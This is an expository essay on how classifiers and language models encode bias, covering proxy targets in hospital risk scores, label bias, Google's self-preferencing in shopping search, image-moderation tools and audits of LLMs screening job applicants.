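When Microsoft withdrew gender classification in 2022, it withdrew emotion too, along with age, hair and make-up. It told existing customers that they would lose access within about a year. For emotion, the company cited the lack of scientific agreement on what emotions are and the difficulty of generalising from faces across regions and groups. After Gender Shades, Microsoft had only reduced the errors within the two gender categories, whereas the withdrawal conceded that the categories themselves were a problem. (Companies can also have commercial reasons for keeping or dropping a label.)

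The European Union has made some of these decisions by law. Since February 2025, its AI Act has banned systems that infer people's emotions from their faces, voices or other biometric data at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. It has also banned systems that use such data to infer an individual's race, political opinions, trade union membership, religious or philosophical beliefs, sex life or sexual orientation. This list doesn't include age or gender. Under the Act's preamble, detecting a smile is not emotion recognition unless the system infers from it that the person is happy, and tiredness and pain don't count as emotions. A realist would draw roughly the same distinctions, since a smile is visible but happiness has to be inferred.

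Emotion recognition is still legal in the EU outside workplaces and schools, but the Act classes it as high-risk, which brings duties such as risk management and human oversight. These duties were due to apply from August 2026. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that amendments now in force postpone them to 2 December 2027, and Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* confirms that the delay covers biometrics. A shop that uses cameras to guess which customers are annoyed therefore doesn't have to meet the high-risk rules until December 2027, but it must already comply with data protection law.

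The Act allows some labelling by race. Its ban exempts the labelling of lawfully acquired biometric datasets, and according to Orrick, the amendments extend the legal basis for processing certain personal data to detect bias. Under these rules, a developer may be able to record the race of volunteers in a test set to check whether a face matcher works equally well for all of them, but it is not allowed to sell a system that infers the race of passers-by.

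## What the system is told to predict, and whose interests that serves

A developer can choose defensible categories and a sensible cut-off and still train a system to predict the wrong thing. Records often don't capture what people care about, such as illness or crime, so developers use a recorded proxy instead. If the proxy understates the real quantity for one group, a system can predict the proxy accurately and still treat that group badly.

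### Costs in place of illness

Many American hospitals and insurers offer extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments, to patients with complex health problems. This help is expensive, so they use commercial software to choose who gets it. By industry estimates, such software scores about 200 million people a year. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, studied one of the most widely used programs, using the records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital.

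The system took in a year of insurance claims, including diagnoses, medicines, costs, age and sex, but not race. It predicted the total cost of each patient's care in the following year. If a patient scored in the top 3%, the hospital automatically put them forward for the program. It asked doctors to consider the rest of the top 45%.

Black patients had to be sicker than White patients to get the same score. At the cut-off for the top 3%, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average, and White patients had 3.8. Black patients also had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia than White patients with the same score.

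The scores were nearly unbiased as predictions of cost, though. Among patients in the top 5%, Black patients later cost $35,541 on average and White patients $34,059. The bias arose because hospitals and insurers spent $1,801 a year less on Black patients than on White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. All the patients were insured, so lack of cover can't explain the gap. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest other causes, including trouble getting transport or time off work, less trust in doctors, and doctors who treat Black patients differently.

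Suppose, using invented numbers, that each chronic condition leads to $9,000 of spending for a White patient and $7,200 for a Black patient, and the program takes everyone with a predicted cost of at least $36,000. A White patient then qualifies with four conditions (36,000 ÷ 9,000), but a Black patient needs five (36,000 ÷ 7,200). Predicting cost more accurately wouldn't help, because the costs actually differ.

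### Changing the target

Obermeyer and colleagues then trained three models on the hospital's data in the same way, again without race, and changed only the target. One predicted total costs, one predicted avoidable costs (those from emergency visits and hospital stays), and one predicted the number of active chronic conditions. The table shows what share of each total the 3% of patients with the highest scores accounted for, and how many of those patients were Black:

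| Target | Total costs | Avoidable costs | Active chronic conditions | Black patients in the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Changing the target from total costs to chronic conditions nearly doubled the share of Black patients. It also made the model worse at finding expensive patients, which matters to whoever pays for their care. But these care programs save money mainly by preventing emergencies, and they increase some other costs, such as home help. So even an insurer that cared only about money should probably have preferred avoidable costs as the target, and that choice would also have helped Black patients.

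The study's best-known figure comes from a simulation in which the researchers replaced healthier White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. This raised the Black share of the top group from 17.7% to 46.5%. The simulation used patients' actual illnesses, which no model can predict perfectly, so the lower figure of 26.7% is a better guide to what changing the target would achieve.

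Doctors could have corrected the scores but mostly didn't. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. Picking at random among patients with similar scores would have given 18.3%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Picking those among them with the most predicted chronic conditions would have given 26.9%.

The researchers contacted the software's maker, which repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and confirmed the result. At the same scores, Black patients in its data had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients. A new target that combined health with cost cut this excess by 84%, to 7,758, in an experiment rather than in hospital use. The maker and the researchers agreed to keep working on a better target for a future version.

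A count of chronic conditions is still a proxy for illness. Someone who seldom sees a doctor may have undiagnosed diabetes, so if Black patients have less access to care, even the new target probably understates their illness.

### Why more data can make it worse

*Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink* (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2023) uses "label bias" to describe the problem of training on a label that differs from the outcome of interest. The differences do most harm when they follow a pattern. A clerk's occasional typing errors roughly cancel out, but if police patrol one district more heavily than another, arrests will overstate crime there compared with elsewhere, however many records the developer collects. In Seattle, for example, researchers found that concentrating police in certain areas led to higher arrest rates for Black people who delivered drugs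 than for white people who did.

When the label doesn't accurately measure the real outcome, an extra input can improve a model's predictions of the label but worsen its predictions of the outcome. Many developers think they should give a model every available input because it will ignore any that don't help, but this is roughly true only if the label is accurate.

In a hypothetical example, two districts have 1,000 people each. In both, 200 people each commit one crime every year and the other 800 never do. Each year, police arrest a random 80% of offenders in the heavily policed district and a random 20% in the other.

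| | Heavily policed | Lightly policed |
|---|---|---|
| **People arrested last year** | 160 | 40 |
| Offend this year | 100% | 100% |
| Arrested this year | 80% | 20% |
| **People not arrested last year** | 840 | 960 |
| Offend this year | 4.8% | 16.7% |
| Arrested this year | 3.8% | 3.3% |

A model that knows only whether someone was arrested last year has to give the same score to people from both districts. If the developer adds the district, the model predicts arrests better. But it now scores a previously arrested person from the heavily policed district at 80% and one from the other district at 20%, although both are certain to offend. Among people with no arrest, it rates those from the heavily policed district as slightly riskier, although they are less than a third as likely to offend. (Heavy policing has already caught most of the offenders there, so a clean record means more.)

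Zanger-Tishler and colleagues prove a rule for such cases. Let Y be the real outcome, Y′ the proxy, Z the extra input and X the other inputs. If the model's prediction is linear in Z, the developer should leave Z out when

Cov(Y, Z | X) and Cov(Y′, Z | X) have opposite signs.

Among people who are otherwise alike, higher values of Z go with more of the proxy but less of the outcome it stands in for, or the other way round. In the example, this is true of the people without an arrest, for whom heavy policing goes with more arrests but fewer crimes.

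Developers can check the second sign but usually not the first, because nobody records all crimes. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues had records of later arrests for 25,918 felony cases from an American county, but had to simulate who reoffended. Adding the area's level of policing made predictions of crime worse under some assumptions about how policing and crime are related, and better under others. So a developer who trains on arrests needs a theory of how arrests come about, which people can reasonably disagree about.

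In health care, the real outcome is easier to measure. The same researchers returned to the hospital study, using an artificial dataset that Obermeyer's team had released to protect patients' privacy. They kept future cost as the target and compared a model with 150 inputs to one with 128, which left out past costs and demographic details such as race. At every program size, the smaller model selected more patients who would have at least three chronic diseases, and more Black patients. Past costs predict future costs very well, but they also reflect past differences in access to care.

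### Values that override an aim and values that complete it

People can choose a bad proxy without a selfish motive. Non-profit hospitals and government agencies also used cost as a proxy, and an actuarial review of the ten most widely used tools measured their accuracy by how well they predicted cost. But a company's interests sometimes affect the results, and Phillips-Brown distinguishes two ways this can happen.

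An external value overrides the system's aim when it makes the system act against that aim. His example is a search engine whose owners support a politician and rank a highly relevant report of her scandal far down the results. An external value complements the aim when it decides a question the aim leaves open, such as how to weigh a page's popularity against its informativeness.

Overriding is avoidable, since the engine could rank the report where it belongs. But if Phillips-Brown is right that relevance alone often can't settle the weights, some outside value will often have to complement it. People can still object to which value was used. Suppose an engineer gives popularity a high weight because that saves computing power. The ranking is then settled by what saves the company money. If Black-run businesses tend to be less popular, they will appear lower than they would have under another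 weighting that was just as faithful to relevance. Phillips-Brown thinks we should ask whether saving money is a legitimate reason for the weighting and how it affects the results.

It can be hard to tell whether a company ranks its own pages highly because they are relevant or because it benefits. The company will naturally say they are the most relevant, and an outsider who doesn't know the ranking weights can't easily show otherwise. Google's treatment of rival shopping sites led to a long legal dispute of this kind.

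### Google Shopping and Foundem

Adam and Shivaun Raff founded Foundem, a British price-comparison site, in 2005. In June 2006, Google changed its algorithm and Foundem fell from the top three results to positions in the 70s, although it still ranked highly on Yahoo's and Microsoft's search engines. The Raffs started a campaign for "search neutrality" in response.

In 2017 the European Commission fined Google €2.42 billion for favouring its own comparison service. According to the Commission, Google displayed its own service prominently and exempted it from the algorithms that demoted rivals. Google replied that its shopping results were useful to customers, which might justify their prominence. But a rule that demotes comparison sites because people don't find them useful should apply to Google's site too, so the exemption is good evidence that Google put its own interests ahead of relevance.

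The decision doesn't settle what happened to Foundem in 2006. Claims Journal's *Google Rivals Line Up Seeking Damages After Record $1 Billion Fine* (2026) says Google began pushing its own service in 2008, two years after Foundem's fall. The first demotion may have had a different cause, such as a general tendency to demote sites that consist mostly of links.

Google appealed and lost in the EU's General Court in 2021 and in its highest court in September 2024. A Berlin court then awarded a German rival, Idealo, €465 million in November 2025. In July 2026 a Stockholm court ordered Google to pay another rival, PriceRunner, nearly $2 billion because Google had "for many years, unlawfully favoured its own price comparison service", as Digital Journal's *Swedish court orders Google pay nearly $2 bn for favouring its price comparisons* (2026) reports. PriceRunner's side expects an appeal to take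 more than a year.

The EU also fined Google about $1 billion that month under the newer Digital Markets Act, partly for favouring its own services. Google says the rivals' lawsuits have no merit. Law360's *Google Says Shopping Search Remedy Ended Antitrust Abuse* reports that Google told a tribunal it had ended the practices behind the 2017 fine.

Google's appeals ended nearly two decades after the conduct began. An executive at a firm that finances some of the lawsuits told Reuters, in a report republished by Claims Journal, that fines are "a cost of doing business". He has an interest in larger awards, but a company that gains enough from a biased ranking can afford to pay for it later.

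### Stated and secret aims

Whether a value overrides a system's aim depends on which aim we mean. Phillips-Brown imagines a search engine whose operator says it gives relevant results but secretly designed it to protect a political party. When the engine hides a relevant page that would embarrass the party, it is biased with respect to its stated aim, but it is doing what it should with respect to its secret aim, because no outside value has interfered.

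It could also be biased with respect to the secret aim. Suppose the developers take less care to protect the party's female politicians, so that embarrassing pages about them appear more often. The women could complain that the system protects them less than it protects the men, even though this bias makes the results more relevant.

The hospital software fits this distinction well, though there is no evidence that its aim was secret. Its scores predicted cost with little bias but were badly biased as predictions of who needed care. If the maker had sold it only to forecast spending, the complaint of bias would have been weaker. But its stated goal was to find patients with complex health needs, so critics could fairly judge it by that standard.

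Being honest about its aim doesn't protect a company from criticism. A hospital that openly gave extra nurses to the most expensive patients would be neutral with respect to its aim, but people could still object to the aim. Phillips-Brown points out that avoiding this kind of bias is worthwhile only to the extent that the aim is worth pursuing.

### Photographs rated as "racy"

Google, Microsoft and Amazon sell tools for detecting sexual images, and website owners use them to moderate what people post. Some of the tools rate how "racy" a picture is, a category that is broader than pornography and includes suggestive poses and revealing clothes. For a Guardian investigation published in February 2023, the journalists Gianluca Mauro and Hilke Schellmann ran hundreds of photographs through such tools. The tools rated pictures of women as more sexually suggestive than comparable pictures of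 men, including pictures of people exercising or in underwear.

Some of the ratings were plainly wrong. The journalists tested a photograph from the US National Cancer Institute that shows how to examine a breast for signs of disease. Google's tool gave it the highest possible score for raciness, and Microsoft's classified it as explicitly sexual with 82% confidence. In another test, Mauro photographed himself without a shirt, and Microsoft's tool gave the picture a raciness score below 22%. When he put on a bra, the score rose to 97%. Less of his chest was showing, so the tool had presumably learned to treat the bra itself as a sign of raciness.

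The comparison between men and women is harder to judge, because raciness depends on how viewers react. In many societies people treat a woman's bare midriff as more suggestive than a man's. A tool that predicts the average viewer's reaction could therefore be accurate and still reproduce a double standard, much as the hospital software accurately predicted unequal spending. The developer or the annotators have to decide whose reactions should count, because the word "racy" doesn't specify this. The AI researcher Margaret Mitchell told the Guardian that straight men had probably labelled the training photographs. This is a guess, but a company could test it by comparing labels from different groups of annotators.

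The tools' customers also have reasons to tolerate these errors. A website that lets pornography through may lose advertisers, whereas hiding a harmless picture usually does little damage to its business. But a dance teacher or an underwear shop that finds customers online can lose income when their pictures are hidden. The journalists also posted two pictures on LinkedIn, which Microsoft owns. After an hour, the picture of two women had eight views and the picture of two bare-chested men had 655. Two posts can't establish that the raciness score caused the difference, but if it did, a high score can sharply reduce the number of people who see a picture.

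### The values of machine learning research

Companies build these systems with methods that mostly come from published research, and researchers have aims and employers too. In *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research*, Birhane, Kalluri and colleagues (2021) examined the 100 most cited papers from two leading conferences in 2008, 2009, 2018 and 2019. They read each paper's abstract, introduction, discussion and conclusion, over 3,500 sentences in all, and noted every quality presented as desirable.

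| | Share of papers |
|---|---|
| Value performance, such as accuracy | 96% |
| Value generalisation to new data or tasks | 89% |
| Value efficiency | 84% |
| Value novelty | 77% |
| Mention no need of society | 68% |
| Mention no possible harm | 98% |

None of the papers mentioned justice, autonomy or respect for persons. The share with company funding or company authors rose from 45% in the earlier two years to 79% in the later two, and the share with an author from a big technology company rose from 13% to 47%.

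Birhane and colleagues argue that researchers define even technical values in ways that favour the powerful. Performance nearly always means the average over all examples, weighted equally. If 900 of 1,000 test photographs show one group and 100 show another, a model that is right about everyone in the first group and half of the second scores 95%. Efficiency could mean making AI accessible to people with old computers, but few of the papers that emphasised it did so to reduce resource use, and many presented it as a way to build larger systems.

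The study is good evidence of what successful researchers chose to emphasise, but weaker evidence of whose interests they served. Authors write for reviewers and have little space, so someone who cares about justice may still leave it out of a paper on a faster algorithm. A mathematical paper may also have no specific harm to discuss. The annotators agreed only moderately on which values a given paper expressed, though they agreed well on which values were most common. The sample also predates the NeurIPS conference's 2020 requirement that authors discuss their work's wider effects.

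The rise in corporate ties doesn't show that companies caused these values either, since university researchers would probably care about accuracy and novelty anyway. *Automatic Detection of Research Values from Scientific Abstracts Across Computer Science Subfields* (2025) studies the same subject on a larger scale, but leaves for future work whether a paper's values are related to who funded it.

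### When commercial interests help

Commercial pressure can also make a system more accurate and fairer. A bank loses money when it turns away someone who would have repaid, so it has a reason to look for groups its classifier underrates. The maker of the hospital software checked the researchers' findings on its own data and helped develop a better target, and Microsoft greatly reduced its errors on darker-skinned women after Gender Shades. But both companies acted after outsiders had found the problem, and a public finding of racial bias is bad for sales.

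This pressure works best when the company or its customers suffer from the errors. Google's users might have switched to another search engine if its results had become obviously worse, but few would have noticed a missing price-comparison site. A patient who didn't get a nurse because of a low score probably never knew about the score.

Human decision makers have employers and interests too. A loan officer may have a sales target, and a doctor may earn more from some treatments than others. Phillips-Brown gives the example of a teacher who marks students' participation from memory and unconsciously favours those whose parents donate to the university. No one told the teacher to do this, and the reason isn't written down anywhere.

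Because a classifier's target is written down, Obermeyer and colleagues could identify the hospital software's mistake and test two alternatives on the same patients. Doing the same with a thousand doctors' ideas of who deserves extra help would be very difficult. But the researchers also needed the system's scores, inputs and target, and companies seldom give outsiders all three.

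## Language models that assess job applicants

A large language model is a program, like those behind ChatGPT, trained on huge amounts of text to predict the next word. When an employer gives it a CV and a job advert and asks whether to interview the applicant, it works as a classifier with the categories "yes" and "no". Outside researchers can test it the same way with thousands of invented applicants, without access to its owner's files. Whether such classifiers are neutral matters to many job seekers. *Monocultural Biases* (Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona, 2026) cites British surveys in which 62% of companies used AI for hiring.

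Testing a model with invented applicants shows whether it has learned to treat people differently because of their race, sex or age.

### The audit method and the human benchmark

The standard test is older than AI. Researchers write an application, make copies that differ only in a sign of the applicant's group, usually the name, and compare the responses. Real applicants, like real defendants, may differ in other ways, but when everything except the name is the same, a consistent difference over many pairs must come from the name. (A name can also suggest someone's class or age, so it isn't a perfect sign of race.)

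In a classic experiment published in 2004, the economists Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan answered job adverts in Boston and Chicago with invented résumés. White-sounding names received 50% more callbacks than Black-sounding ones. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) puts that gap at about 3.2 percentage points, compared with a callback rate of 6.5% for Black-sounding names. In 2022 Patrick Kline, Evan Rose and Christopher Walters reported on some 83,000 applications to 108 of the largest American companies. Distinctively Black names reduced the chance of a reply by 2.1 percentage points, or 1.6 points after adjusting for employer and occupation. Discrimination varied widely between employers.

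### Name swaps with fourteen models

Gao and his co-authors copied the design of the 2022 experiment. They took about 6,000 real American job adverts and created four pairs of applicants for each, identical except for a distinctively Black or White name. They told fourteen language models to act as a hiring manager and say only whether the applicant should get a phone interview. They then ran a similar test for gender. The table shows five of the models, with the gaps in percentage points:

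| Model | Released | White minus Black callback rate | Male minus female callback rate | Black–White pairs with different answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo (OpenAI) | May 2023 | +2.12 | +1.92 | 5.8% |
| Claude 3 Haiku (Anthropic) | March 2024 | −0.35 | −5.80 | 9.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini (OpenAI) | July 2024 | −0.61 | −1.85 | 3.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B (Meta) | July 2024 | −3.01 | −0.84 | 15.2% |
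| GPT-5.4-mini (OpenAI) | March 2026 | −0.14 | +0.11 | 7.4% |

Gaps of 0.35 points or less in this table are not statistically significant. GPT-3.5-turbo, the only model from 2023, favoured White and male names. None of the later models significantly favoured either, and most slightly favoured Black and female names. The preference seems to have reversed between generations, but a single model is limited evidence about the older generation.

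GPT-3.5-turbo's gap of 2.12 percentage points is larger than the 1.6 points in the 2022 field experiment, but the two aren't easy to compare because the model accepted 91% of applicants. At that rate, applicants with White names got only about 2% more callbacks than those with Black names, compared with 50% more in 2004. But the model rejected roughly 10% of applicants with Black names and 8% of those with White names, so those with Black names were about a quarter more likely to be rejected.

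The last column shows that GPT-5.4-mini gave different answers to the two applicants in 1,775 pairs, even though it had no measurable racial gap on average. Only the White applicant got through in 871 of those pairs, and only the Black applicant in 904. The researchers had used settings meant to make answers repeatable, so the names probably caused the differences, but without consistently favoring either race. This is noise rather than bias, but an applicant who missed an interview because of her name was still treated arbitrarily.

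### More likely to be hired, but for less money

A model can favour a group on one question and disadvantage it on another. In *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (April 2026), Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo gave seven models 120 real résumés with varying names or pronouns. In separate queries, they asked how qualified the candidate was, whether to hire them, and how much to pay them. Across all the models, women were about 14% more likely to be hired than men with the same résumé, and generally got higher ratings for their qualifications. But most of the models recommended paying women less.

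The largest pay gap came from a small Mistral model, which offered female consultants 89 cents for every dollar it offered male ones when the prompt told it to uphold diversity, equity and inclusion. The study tested roughly a thousand combinations of model, prompt, type of name and field of work, so chance probably explains part of this result. Averaged over all fields, the gap was under 3 cents, and GPT-4 and Gemini didn't offer women less on average. The researchers point out that American women in full-time work earned 84 cents per dollar earned by men in 2024, but that figure compares people in different jobs, while the models were judging identical résumés.

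All seven models date from 2023 or early 2024. *Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, November 2026), a larger study, found a similar pay gap, though it also included some old models. The researchers made twelve versions of each of 2,484 anonymous résumés and asked five models to estimate a salary. Every model's average estimate was higher for the male versions, by 1.0% to 2.8%.

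The versions differed in more than the name, however. A man might be "decisive" and a woman "empathetic", because people often describe men and women that way. When Keita and colleagues gave both versions the same adjectives, a male name, title and pronouns still raised the estimate in three of four models when the models were told to act as an ordinary recruiter, but in only one when they were told to act as a senior expert. Where this effect was detectable, it accounted for between a third and three fifths of the gap, and the wording accounted for the rest.

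Both this study and Gao's included GPT-4o-mini. The model invited women to phone interviews more often than men, but estimated that a man would earn about $899 more than a woman with the same record. An auditor who tested only one of these tasks and assumed the same bias in the other would have got its direction wrong.

### Why audits disagree

Some studies disagree because they average over groups that a model treats differently. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) summarises a 2025 audit of over 360,000 résumés, in which leading models gave Black men lower scores but Black women higher ones. A study that compared applicants only by race could have found almost no difference, because the two effects would offset each other.

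The prompt also affects the models' decisions. Keita and colleagues describe a 2024 study in which the models' acceptance rates varied across 820 wordings of the request. They also cite a 2025 study by Karvonen and Marks, in which simple instructions not to discriminate stopped working once the prompt included realistic context. Interview rates then differed by up to 12 percentage points, in favour of Black and female candidates. A model that shows no bias in a simple test may therefore become biased when an employer adds its own details.

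Models can also behave differently when they compare candidates than when they score them one at a time. In *Evaluating LLM Behavior in Hiring*, Hoffmann, Jouffroy and colleagues (2026) studied this at Malt, a large European freelance marketplace where they work. They combined 10,800 invented profiles of software developers with 16 projects and had Gemini 2.0 Flash, a model Malt uses, rate each match on a ten-point scale. A female or Arabic-sounding name changed the average score by 0.002 points or less, while too little experience lowered the score by up to 2.25 points. The model relied more on gender, ethnicity and education when it ranked profiles side by side.

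Even though average scores differed very little in the scoring task, the model applied different standards. An Arabic-named man who matched the project perfectly scored 0.026 points below an identical man with a European name. But the model penalised him 0.071 points less for lacking experience, so an inexperienced Arabic-named man scored 0.045 points above an equally inexperienced man with a European name. The model was also harsher on Arabic-named men with no reputation on the platform yet. These effects are too small to matter in most decisions, but they show how opposite biases can cancel out in an average. Hoffmann and colleagues explain how to run the same test on human recruiters but haven't done it, so whether people's standards vary more is still unknown.

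A model's answers to questions about workers don't reliably show which applicants it will choose. *BiasLab* (Guey, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) asked ten models in twelve languages whether they agreed with statements about workers, and all ten leaned towards older workers and female managers. But when Bone and colleagues had ten other models choose between applicants, all ten preferred younger ones.

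### What training adds and later correction changes

In 2018 it emerged that an experimental Amazon program for ranking résumés had learned from past data to mark down those containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club". Language models learn from much broader material, but it also links names with occupations and personal qualities.

Developers then change the model's behaviour in a second stage, called post-training, by showing it examples of good answers and rewarding it for producing similar ones. Bone and colleagues measured the effect by testing ten models from different companies before and after this stage. Each test presented a job and two suitable applicants, and the researchers varied one applicant's name and graduation year.

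Post-training can reverse a bias. It turned a 6.5-point disadvantage for Black applicants in IBM's Granite 4 into a 1.0-point advantage, and almost eliminated a 7.1-point disadvantage in Google's Gemma 3. In Nvidia's Nemotron Nano 3, a preference for women grew from 3.3 to 9.8 points. Gao and colleagues suggest that this kind of correction explains why newer models favour Black and female names. That may be right for some models, but without Gemma and Granite, the average racial shift in Bone's study was close to zero.

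Post-training affected older applicants more uniformly, reducing their chances in eight of the ten models, and by 3.6 points on average. Granite 4 went from no age gap to a 10-point disadvantage for people over 45 compared with those under 35. In one family of models, the researchers traced the change to the step where developers train the model on example answers. That step also did the most to improve the model's ability to match applicants' skills to the job, so developers can't simply leave it out.

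Post-training also made the models agree more often. At least nine of the ten models rejected the same applicant in 5.6% of cases before post-training and 17.3% afterwards. The later figure averaged 20.1% for older applicants and 14.5% for younger ones. Much of this agreement probably reflects real differences in suitability. But if most companies use models with the same bias against older people, these applicants can't escape it by applying elsewhere, like the customer whom one program misidentifies in every shop.

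### Order effects and repeated runs

Language models often favour a candidate because of where she appears in the prompt. In David Rozado's study of 22 models, most were substantially more likely to choose whichever applicant came first. Suppose a model picks the first of two equally good applicants 60% of the time, regardless of gender. An auditor who always lists the woman first will wrongly conclude that the model favours women by 60 to 40.

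Bone and colleagues removed this error from their audit by running each pair in both orders. The error still disadvantages an applicant whose employer runs the comparison once and lists her second. If the employer's software lists people alphabetically, the order effect also becomes a bias against people with names late in the alphabet.

Even with the same CVs in the same prompt, the answers can change. Ul Haq, Rigoni and colleagues (2026), in *Fast, Cheap, and Fair?*, scored 572 CVs for eleven jobs seven times over. They compared two of OpenAI's language models, GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6.1 Sol, with two "decision models", JEV and Laya, which return probabilities for a fixed set of answers without writing any text. They then looked at how many of the top five places for each job changed between runs, and at how well each model told suitable applicants from unsuitable ones in a second set of CVs:

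| | Top-five places that changed | Chance of ranking a suitable CV above an unsuitable one |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 29.6% | 65% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 18.3% | 64% |
| JEV | 2.9% | 63% |
| Laya | 0% | 52% |

With GPT-6 Luna, about one and a half of the five places on a shortlist changed from run to run, partly because tied scores were common. Changing a candidate's stated group or name altered its shortlists about as much as running it again did. The study found no significant demographic effect on either GPT-6 model's scores, but it could have missed a small one because the results varied so much between runs. JEV was consistent enough for the researchers to detect biases, which were tiny, with a largest difference between groups of 0.37 points on a 100-point scale.

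These results count against the claim that machines are consistent. A language model can offer an applicant an interview one day and reject the same applicant on another. An employer can reduce the problem by averaging several runs in different orders, but this costs more. Consistency also doesn't guarantee accuracy, since Laya gave identical answers every time and was hardly better than guessing.

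### People and machines with the same applicants

The strongest evidence that machines can be fairer than recruiters comes from experiments with real applicants. Avery, Ip and colleagues (*A Brave New World of Hiring*, 2026) advertised three kinds of technology job in the United States and received 3,296 applications. Professional recruiters and a commercial AI tool (not necessarily a language model) independently scored the same 1,019 interviews.

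Shortlists based on the AI's scores contained over 10 percentage points more women than the recruiters' shortlists, and over 7 points more people from under-represented racial minorities. This alone doesn't show that the recruiters were biased, because the AI's scores for these groups could have been too high. But the scores were generally at least twice as good as the recruiters' judgements at predicting whether applicants had a job a year later, and how senior it was. This result is more impressive if other employers also favoured men, because that should have made scores that favoured women less accurate predictors. However, employment and seniority don't measure how well applicants did their jobs.

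The recruiters were inconsistent in ways that the tool wasn't. Their scores varied with the time of day, and their view of an applicant's first answer influenced how they scored the later ones.

The same experiment also shows that automation can put women off before anyone scores them. Some applicants had to record answers to questions on a website, without an interviewer. Only 40% completed this step, whereas 85% of those who didn't have to do an interview confirmed they were still interested. Women were 5.1 percentage points less likely than men to finish the recorded interview. An employer that adopted both the interviews and the scoring tool could lose some of the women the tool would have shortlisted.

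In another field experiment, *Voice AI in Firms*, Jabarian and Henkel (2025) assigned about 70,000 applicants to an interview with a human recruiter, an AI voice agent or a choice between the two. People made the hiring decisions. Applicants interviewed by AI were 12% more likely to get an offer, contrary to recruiters' predictions. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026) reports that 18% more of them started the job and stayed at least a month. Jabarian told Chicago Booth that applicants reported half as much gender discrimination after an AI interview as after a human one.

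The study is good evidence that AI can interview job applicants fairly, at least for the customer-service jobs it covered. It is weaker evidence about whether AI can judge applicants fairly, because human recruiters evaluated every interview.

### What name swaps leave out

A name-swap audit can't detect bias triggered by other details in a CV. *Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions* (Anzenberg, Samajpati and colleagues, 2025) tested several models on about 10,000 real applications with names and other personal details removed. GPT-4o gave scores at or above the median to 76.6% of Asian applicants, 65.9% of Black applicants and 59.3% of Native American applicants. The lowest rate was 77% of the highest, and American regulators treat a ratio below 80% as a warning sign.

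The applicants' qualifications may have differed, but the researchers' program, Match Score, had nearly equal rates for all races and predicted more accurately who would get an interview or an offer. The researchers work for Eightfold, which makes Match Score, so they have a stake in this result. Their measure of accuracy is also debatable because it treats employers' past decisions as correct. If those employers had already seen Match Score's ratings, the program would have had an unfair advantage.

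Real hiring also has several stages. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* describes an audit of about 497,000 records from a partly automated public employment service. Overall, the groups fared equally, but the audit found gaps by age, salary and some combinations of characteristics. A one-step test of a language model would miss gaps that arise at other stages and can't show whether recruiters adopt the model's bias or correct it.

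Most audits also test general-purpose models with prompts that researchers wrote. Employers often buy specialised products and add their own instructions and cut-offs. Outsiders rarely see these, but lawsuits may reveal more. In June 2026, according to Gao and colleagues, a federal judge in California ruled that the software company Workday must face claims that its screening tools discriminated against Black, female and older applicants.

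## People who act on a classifier's output

People usually defend a biased classifier by saying that it only gives advice and a person makes the decision. A recruiter can interview an applicant whom the software ranked low, and a detective can see that a suggested match looks nothing like the suspect. The Home Office relied on this defence in 2025, after tests found racial bias in the program that British police use to search custody photographs. Its *Summary accuracy and equitability evaluation of Cognitec FaceVACS DBScan ID v55* said that "established training, processes and operational practices protect the public from the identified bias".

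This only works if reviewers notice when the classifier is wrong, feel free to disagree with it, and don't add biases of their own. Even then, a human check can reduce errors without making them more even across groups. At a cut-off of 0.8, that program produced 550 false positives per 10,000 searches for Black people and 4 for White people. If reviewers reject 90% of false matches whatever the person's race, 55 and 0.4 remain. That is a large benefit for Black people, but the ratio between the groups is the same as before. To reduce false positives for Black people to 4 per 10,000, reviewers would have to reject over 99% of them, and the other-race effect makes this harder for White reviewers.

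### Judges who follow recommendations

In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright (2024) studied how free judges are to disagree with an algorithm. Before June 2011, bail judges in Kentucky saw an algorithm's prediction of each defendant's risk but got no advice on how to use it. Then the state added a recommendation not to require money bail for anyone with a low or moderate risk score. The predictions stayed the same, so Albright could study the effect of the advice separately.

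She compared defendants just below the line between moderate and high risk, who got the lenient recommendation, with those just above it, who didn't. Other things differed at that line, so she subtracted the difference that already existed before June 2011. The recommendation increased lenient decisions in these borderline cases by about 50%. Across all low- and moderate-risk cases, it increased them by 10 to 15 percentage points.

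If judges used the algorithm only for information, the recommendation should have had no effect, because they already knew the risk. Albright argues that it gave them "reputational cover". If a released defendant commits a violent crime, a judge who followed the recommendation can share the blame with the legislature that wrote it, while one who ignored a recommendation has more to explain. The results fit this theory but don't prove it, since some judges may just have wanted to do what the legislature asked. In this case the pressure favoured leniency, but a recommendation to jail people could presumably push judges towards jailing them.

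The recommendation also widened a racial gap. Everyone with the same score got the same recommendation, but it helped Black defendants less than white defendants, mainly because judges who saw more Black defendants were less likely to follow it.

This can happen even if no judge treats the races differently. In an invented example, two judges each hear 1,000 cases with only Black and white defendants. One judge's defendants are 10% Black, and the recommendation raises her rate of lenient decisions by 20 percentage points for both races. The other's defendants are 50% Black, and the recommendation raises his rate by 5 points for both races. Across the two courts, lenient decisions become 7.5 points more common for Black defendants (45 of 600) and 14.6 points more common for white defendants (205 of 1,400).

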